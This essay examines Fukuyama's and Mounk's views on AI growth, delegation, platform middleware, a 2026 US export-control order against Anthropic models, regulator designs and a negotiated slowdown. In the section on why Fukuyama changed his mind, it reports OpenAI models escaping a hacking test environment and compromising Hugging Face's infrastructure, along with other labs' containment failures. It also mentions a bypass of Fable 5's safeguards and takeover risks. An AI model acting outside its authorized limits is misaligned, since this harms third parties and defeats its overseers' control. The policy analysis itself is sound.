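Mounk, Persuasion's founder, is far more confident about the economic effects. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he calls the comparison with the Industrial Revolution "a conservative estimate" and thinks AI could end material scarcity if people use it well. He complains that much of the press refuses to see this. Some articles portray chatbots as incompetent, some call them "stochastic parrots", machines that merely repeat likely sequences of words, and others say their economic impact is greatly exaggerated because the promised productivity gains haven't appeared.

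Mounk does not name Fukuyama and mainly targets large outlets such as The New Yorker. Fukuyama also does not fit the description well, since he expects "huge productivity gains" from AI and points to robotaxis as an example. He doubts whether such gains can add up to growth of 10 percent or more.

Mounk and Fukuyama agree about why change is slow. Mounk writes that a new technology raises productivity only once organizations have changed enough to use it. By his account, studies suggest that AI already matches the best doctors at interpreting test results and at many diagnoses, yet medicine has changed little because the rules are strict and doctors have a strong incentive to avoid being replaced. The case is much like Fukuyama's water authority. But Mounk expects such resistance to give way sooner or later, especially once companies can produce capable robots in large numbers, while Fukuyama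 treats it as a lasting feature of societies.

The historical comparisons don't clearly favor either Mounk or Fukuyama. Mounk points out that the internet justified the hype of the 1990s, and that the Nasdaq stock index is four times higher than before the dot-com crash. Yet the internet transformed the economy without bringing explosive growth, as Kurzweil's failed forecast shows. Mounk's comparison with Malthus is a bigger problem for Fukuyama. Malthus described the dangers of population growth accurately for every period up to his own, but was wrong about what came after. Fukuyama makes a similar argument when he warns that the world will run out of land and water, and new technology has proved such arguments wrong before.

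One of Mounk's readers wrote that AI companies are more like steel mills than software firms, because they must buy more equipment to produce more. This supports Fukuyama's distinction between software and physical goods. Machine intelligence needs chip factories, power stations and electricians, so it is subject to some of the shortages it is supposed to relieve.

### Slow growth and serious danger

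Fukuyama can doubt explosive growth and still fear AI, because the harm he fears does not require a booming economy. A ministry can give an AI agent control over its weapons while the economy grows by only 2 percent a year. It is also easier to destroy things than to build them. Building a city's water system takes years and the cooperation of thousands of people, but an attacker who got into its controls might shut it down in a day.

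Others who expect more from the technology share the fear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes both the abundance that AI could bring and the risks of an AI takeover, new weapons, and seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that higher productivity may come with a concentration of global power that undermines political institutions.

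If Fukuyama is right about growth, though, some dangers become less urgent. An AI system that needed its own mines and factories before it could do without people would face the same shortages as everyone else, which would give people more time to notice what was happening.

His two arguments also seem to conflict. In the column on growth, a union can keep automation out of the water authority, while in the essay on delegation, competition pushes organizations to hand more decisions to machines. The difference may lie in who has to agree. A manager can often give a task to an AI agent without asking anyone outside the office, but a mayor who wants to replace the city's pipes has to persuade the residents, the union and the finance minister. If so, people could lose a good deal of control to machines well before growth picked up.

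## Regulation, concentrated power and a negotiated slowdown

If people can lose control of AI agents well before the economy changes much, somebody has to limit what the companies that build them may do. Fukuyama wants a public regulator to do this and, since September 2026, has also favored a negotiated slowdown. This is a large change from his position on social media, where he wanted to give users more choice and keep the government out of decisions about speech.

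### Middleware and the power of platforms

Fukuyama set out his remedy for social media in "How to Save Democracy From Technology", an early 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article written with Barak Richman and Ashish Goel. A few companies decided which posts and search results most Americans saw. The article compares this power to a loaded gun left on a table, which the people nearby may not want to fire but somebody worse could pick up. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he alone could make such decisions for everybody on the platform. He restored accounts that its earlier managers had banned, and later used the platform to campaign for Donald Trump.

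Under the middleware proposal, a platform would keep running its accounts and network but give up its monopoly on filtering and ranking posts. A user could choose a service run by a newspaper, a university or a church. The platform would pass that service the posts available to her, and the service would hide some, label others as doubtful and rank the rest. Another user could choose a different service and see a different feed drawn from the same posts. The government would require platforms to open their systems but would not control what anyone read.

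Fukuyama preferred this to state control of content because the First Amendment protects most false and hateful speech, and because Americans are too divided to agree on what counts as misinformation. He also doubted that breaking up the companies would help for long. People join the network their friends use, so one fragment of Facebook would probably grow until it replaced the original.

Middleware would spread power out without making anybody better informed, since a person who believes conspiracy theories could choose a service that supplies them. The legal scholar Daphne Keller raised more practical doubts about how the services would earn money and about privacy, since ranking a user's feed would require access to posts that friends had shared only with that user.

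User choice helps much less with AI agents than with filters, because a bad filter mostly affects the person who chose it, while an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers harms people who never chose it. The users who most want a dangerous agent are also the least likely to pick a service that restrains it.

### Dependence on large companies

Fukuyama expects AI to worsen the existing problem of private power. He told Mounk in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama* that AI is "above all, a technology that benefits from economies of scale". In his view, the rewards will go to the people at the top of a few companies, while many of those who work at computers lose their livelihoods. Trusts such as Standard Oil posed a similar problem in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and the government later used antitrust law to break them up. Fukuyama is not sure that future governments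 will have the power to do it again.

Fukuyama also worries about dependence on technology. He builds his own computers, and says he hates Apple's products because the company makes them hard to open and repair. Many young people can't read a map because they grew up with satellite navigation, and he fears a generation that can't do anything without an AI system. He has noticed the beginnings of this in himself, as he has forgotten much of the programming he once knew and had help from Claude, Anthropic's model, in moving his databases to new software.

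A company that many people can't do without has power over them, even if it never uses that power. A government that can switch off the company's product also has power over them, as Anthropic's customers found out in June 2026.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The dispute began with a model called Mythos. In a column quoted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* wrote that Anthropic had declined to release Mythos to the public that spring, citing safety concerns. Instead, he wrote, the company previewed it to the US government and some companies. Anthropic then built a version with safeguards, called Fable. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its customers, found a way around some of the safeguards. The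 White House heard about this and thought Anthropic's response was inadequate.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter issued under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, to stop "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Froman called the result a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days.

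Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But no law set those standards. An executive order of 2 June had created an officially voluntary framework for federal oversight. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that on paper Anthropic was free to release Fable without asking anyone. The company was also in a bitter dispute with the Department of War, and it supported Democratic candidates. An outsider could not easily tell whether the government was acting on a security risk or punishing an opponent.

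Anthropic was not the only company affected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that by late June, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The commentary concluded that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice.

### The call for a regulator

Fukuyama's "We Need an AI Regulator" followed in August. Readers at Persuasion discussed it in light of what one of them called "Trump's chaotic intervention against Anthropic". The intervention supports the case for a regulator better than an accident would have, because it showed that the government will intervene by letter when it has no agency or published standard to rely on.

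Several proposals for regulating AI were already circulating that summer. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers. The AI agency would use technical tests to decide whether a company could release a powerful model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had spoken of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. According to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, the administration later backed away from the phrase. The piece opposes licensing but says the June order might lead to something far worse.

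A third design is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it. In a Lawfare podcast of 18 August, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed reports that the White House was reviewing a version of FINRA for AI. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for a standards body led by the United States.

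Fukuyama's theory of bureaucracy offers a way to compare these designs. An agency should have as much discretion as its staff can use well, and the law should protect the agency from a president who wants to use it against enemies. A body like FINRA could pay salaries that attract engineers from AI companies, but it would depend on those companies for its income. An agency like the FAA would answer to the public more directly but would probably struggle to hire such engineers.

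The FAA lacked the staff to check everything itself, so it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would likewise be delegating to the firms it was supposed to control if it relied on their own tests.

### Why Fukuyama changed his mind

Fukuyama's "Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk", published in September 2026, describes two camps, the doomers and the people he calls accelerationists, who expect vast benefits from AI and oppose slowing it. Fukuyama now takes some of the doomers' scenarios seriously and concludes that regulation and a negotiated slowdown are increasingly necessary. He had already called delegation to AI agents an existential threat in June 2025, so the change is less sudden than the title suggests. His call for a slowdown goes well beyond the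 modest remedies he proposed in 2023.

Fukuyama cites two events, the release of Mythos and an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic at first kept Mythos from the public, so "release" is not quite accurate. Withholding it makes the episode stronger evidence in one respect, because a company with much to gain from selling its best model judged it too dangerous to sell, though critics such as Douthat also saw hype in the announcement.

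The attack took place in July. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the European Union's AI Office. A leading company had failed to keep its models inside a test, but the attack doesn't show that the models formed a hostile purpose of their own, because OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise. LawAI (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures of their own within a few weeks.

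Neither event fits Fukuyama's theory of delegation neatly. A hospital that gives an agent too much authority has chosen to do so, but nobody authorized OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face's computers. The attack therefore adds to his argument by showing that an agent can act outside the limits its makers set, even while they are testing it. It does not come close to showing that such an agent could cause human extinction, since the models damaged one company's systems and people regained control.

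Barrett (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same summer. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, he describes a meeting in New Jersey where neighbours questioned their congresswoman about self-improving machines. He thought their grim mood understandable but urged readers to treat the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as misdirection. Executives do have reasons to exaggerate, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that is a good reason to discount their predictions. It is less reason to discount reports of the Hugging Face attack, because the attack embarrassed the company that disclosed it.

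### What a slowdown would require

The case for negotiating a slowdown comes from competition. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six months testing their models before training stronger ones. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each therefore has a reason not to wait, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up testing less than they wanted. An agreement solves this only if each company can check that the other is keeping it.

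Company leaders were by then asking for something similar. In June Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Amodei published a long essay on 12 September, and within two days the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, replied that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies and stop passing the problem to politicians. Companies could test more without waiting for a law, but the first to hold back puts itself at a disadvantage, because the others have to keep up with the firm least interested in safety.

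Countries face the same difficulty. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan said that stronger regulation was urgent but that the race with China made it harder to slow down. A treaty would need inspections, which would be harder for AI than for a nuclear program but easier than for the gene-editing laboratories that worried Fukuyama in 2023. The data centers where companies train the strongest models are huge and use a lot of electricity, but satellites cannot show what their computers are doing, and a finished model is a file that somebody can copy.

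A reader at Persuasion argued that Fukuyama contradicts himself, because AI needs global regulation and he has spent a decade promoting civic nationalism, which asks people to be loyal to a particular country. The reader wanted global democracy and citizenship. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without shared citizenship or much trust. Fukuyama's position requires governments strong enough to keep their promises and enforce them on their own companies, which is close to what he means by state capacity.

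### The danger of authoritarian drift

As a liberal, Fukuyama wants power to be both capable and limited, which explains how he can favour middleware for platforms and a regulator for AI. With platforms, he feared that officials would control speech. With AI, he feared that private companies would build something no public body could restrain. These remedies can conflict, because people now get answers to a large share of their questions from AI models, and an agency that licenses models could pressure companies over their models' answers about politics.

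One reader of "We Need an AI Regulator" took this worry further, writing that democracies may take on "the logic of authoritarian governance" to defend themselves if they adopt "model pre-approval", centralized licensing and emergency decisions by the executive. History would then end in the opposite way from the one Fukuyama described. The reader hoped for a "democratic acceleration capacity", the ability of a government to act fast enough to control AI while remaining accountable for how it does so.

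Licensing alone does not make a country authoritarian. Democracies have licensed medicines and aircraft for generations, and companies can sue the agencies. Emergency powers are more dangerous because officials can use them without explaining themselves, and the June order is a good example. Froman complained of "few if any constraints" on how far the state can intervene in private companies. A law could add some constraints by requiring the government to publish its safety standards, give written reasons for a ban and let a judge review it quickly. It could also make emergency orders expire unless the agency publicly renewed them.

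These safeguards work only if courts and legislators are willing to enforce them. Fukuyama has defended legal limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, and an AI regulator would need that protection more than most agencies. A president who controlled the regulator could cite national security to shut down a rival's product a month before an election. The need for secrecy makes this problem harder to solve, because evidence that a model can break into banks would also show others how to do it.

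Foreigners would have little protection even under a good American law. Douthat's column, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), points out that if the world's economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, the US government will be able to cut off their access. People in Singapore or France cannot vote that government out, so they would need a treaty or models of their own to provide the checks that Fukuyama relies on within the United States.

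### Capture and procedure

Another of Fukuyama's readers asked how a government "almost completely captured by private interests" could regulate AI for the public. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly criticizes the Trump administration for gutting agencies and being susceptible to outside interests. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) agrees that AI needs regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

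The companies' proposals give some grounds for this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified preemption, meaning federal rules that override state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger or the institutions that would assess it. A company could benefit quickly from preemption while the public was still waiting for a system to assess danger.

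In the conversation with Mounk, Fukuyama granted that corporate interests had at least partly captured many American agencies by the 1960s, but argued that the reaction did lasting harm. Ambitious young progressives had once joined the government to build dams and bring electricity to the upper South, but their successors joined law firms that sue the government to stop it from doing things. Fukuyama describes the result as a trap in which people who distrust the government won't pay for it, so it performs badly and confirms their distrust.

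The reply is persuasive about the long run, but it is less help in deciding whether to give a new agency power over AI now, with the officials the country has. Commerce Department staff were already responsible for testing models. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the department renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, and Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed center early access to their models. An office that changes purpose so quickly will find it hard to keep expert staff or earn the companies' trust.

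Some cures for capture would worsen a separate problem, excessive procedure. Public hearings, long comment periods and lawsuits make it harder for a company to win favours in private, but they also take time. A federal rule often takes more than a year to write, and by then the companies may have replaced the models it was written for. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions cannot keep up. A slowdown would give a regulator time to hire people and learn how to test the models.

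Fukuyama's own approach would be to let capable officials decide quickly and hold them to account afterwards. Congress could set the goal in law and leave the tests to the agency, which could revise them for each generation of models. Companies would have reason to try to capture an agency with that much freedom, so it would also need secure funding and limits on staff leaving for jobs at those companies. In Bauer's *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (2026), an interview of 15 October, Fukuyama suggested that the years after Trump may bring civil service reforms that were previously out of reach. Such reforms would help a regulator in the 2030s, but they could come too late for AI if the companies move quickly before then.

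### Early December 2026

In early December, the main questions were still who would write the rules and who would enforce them. In a new essay, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) expected the argument to move to Congress, where Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, still disagreed about how to deal with China.
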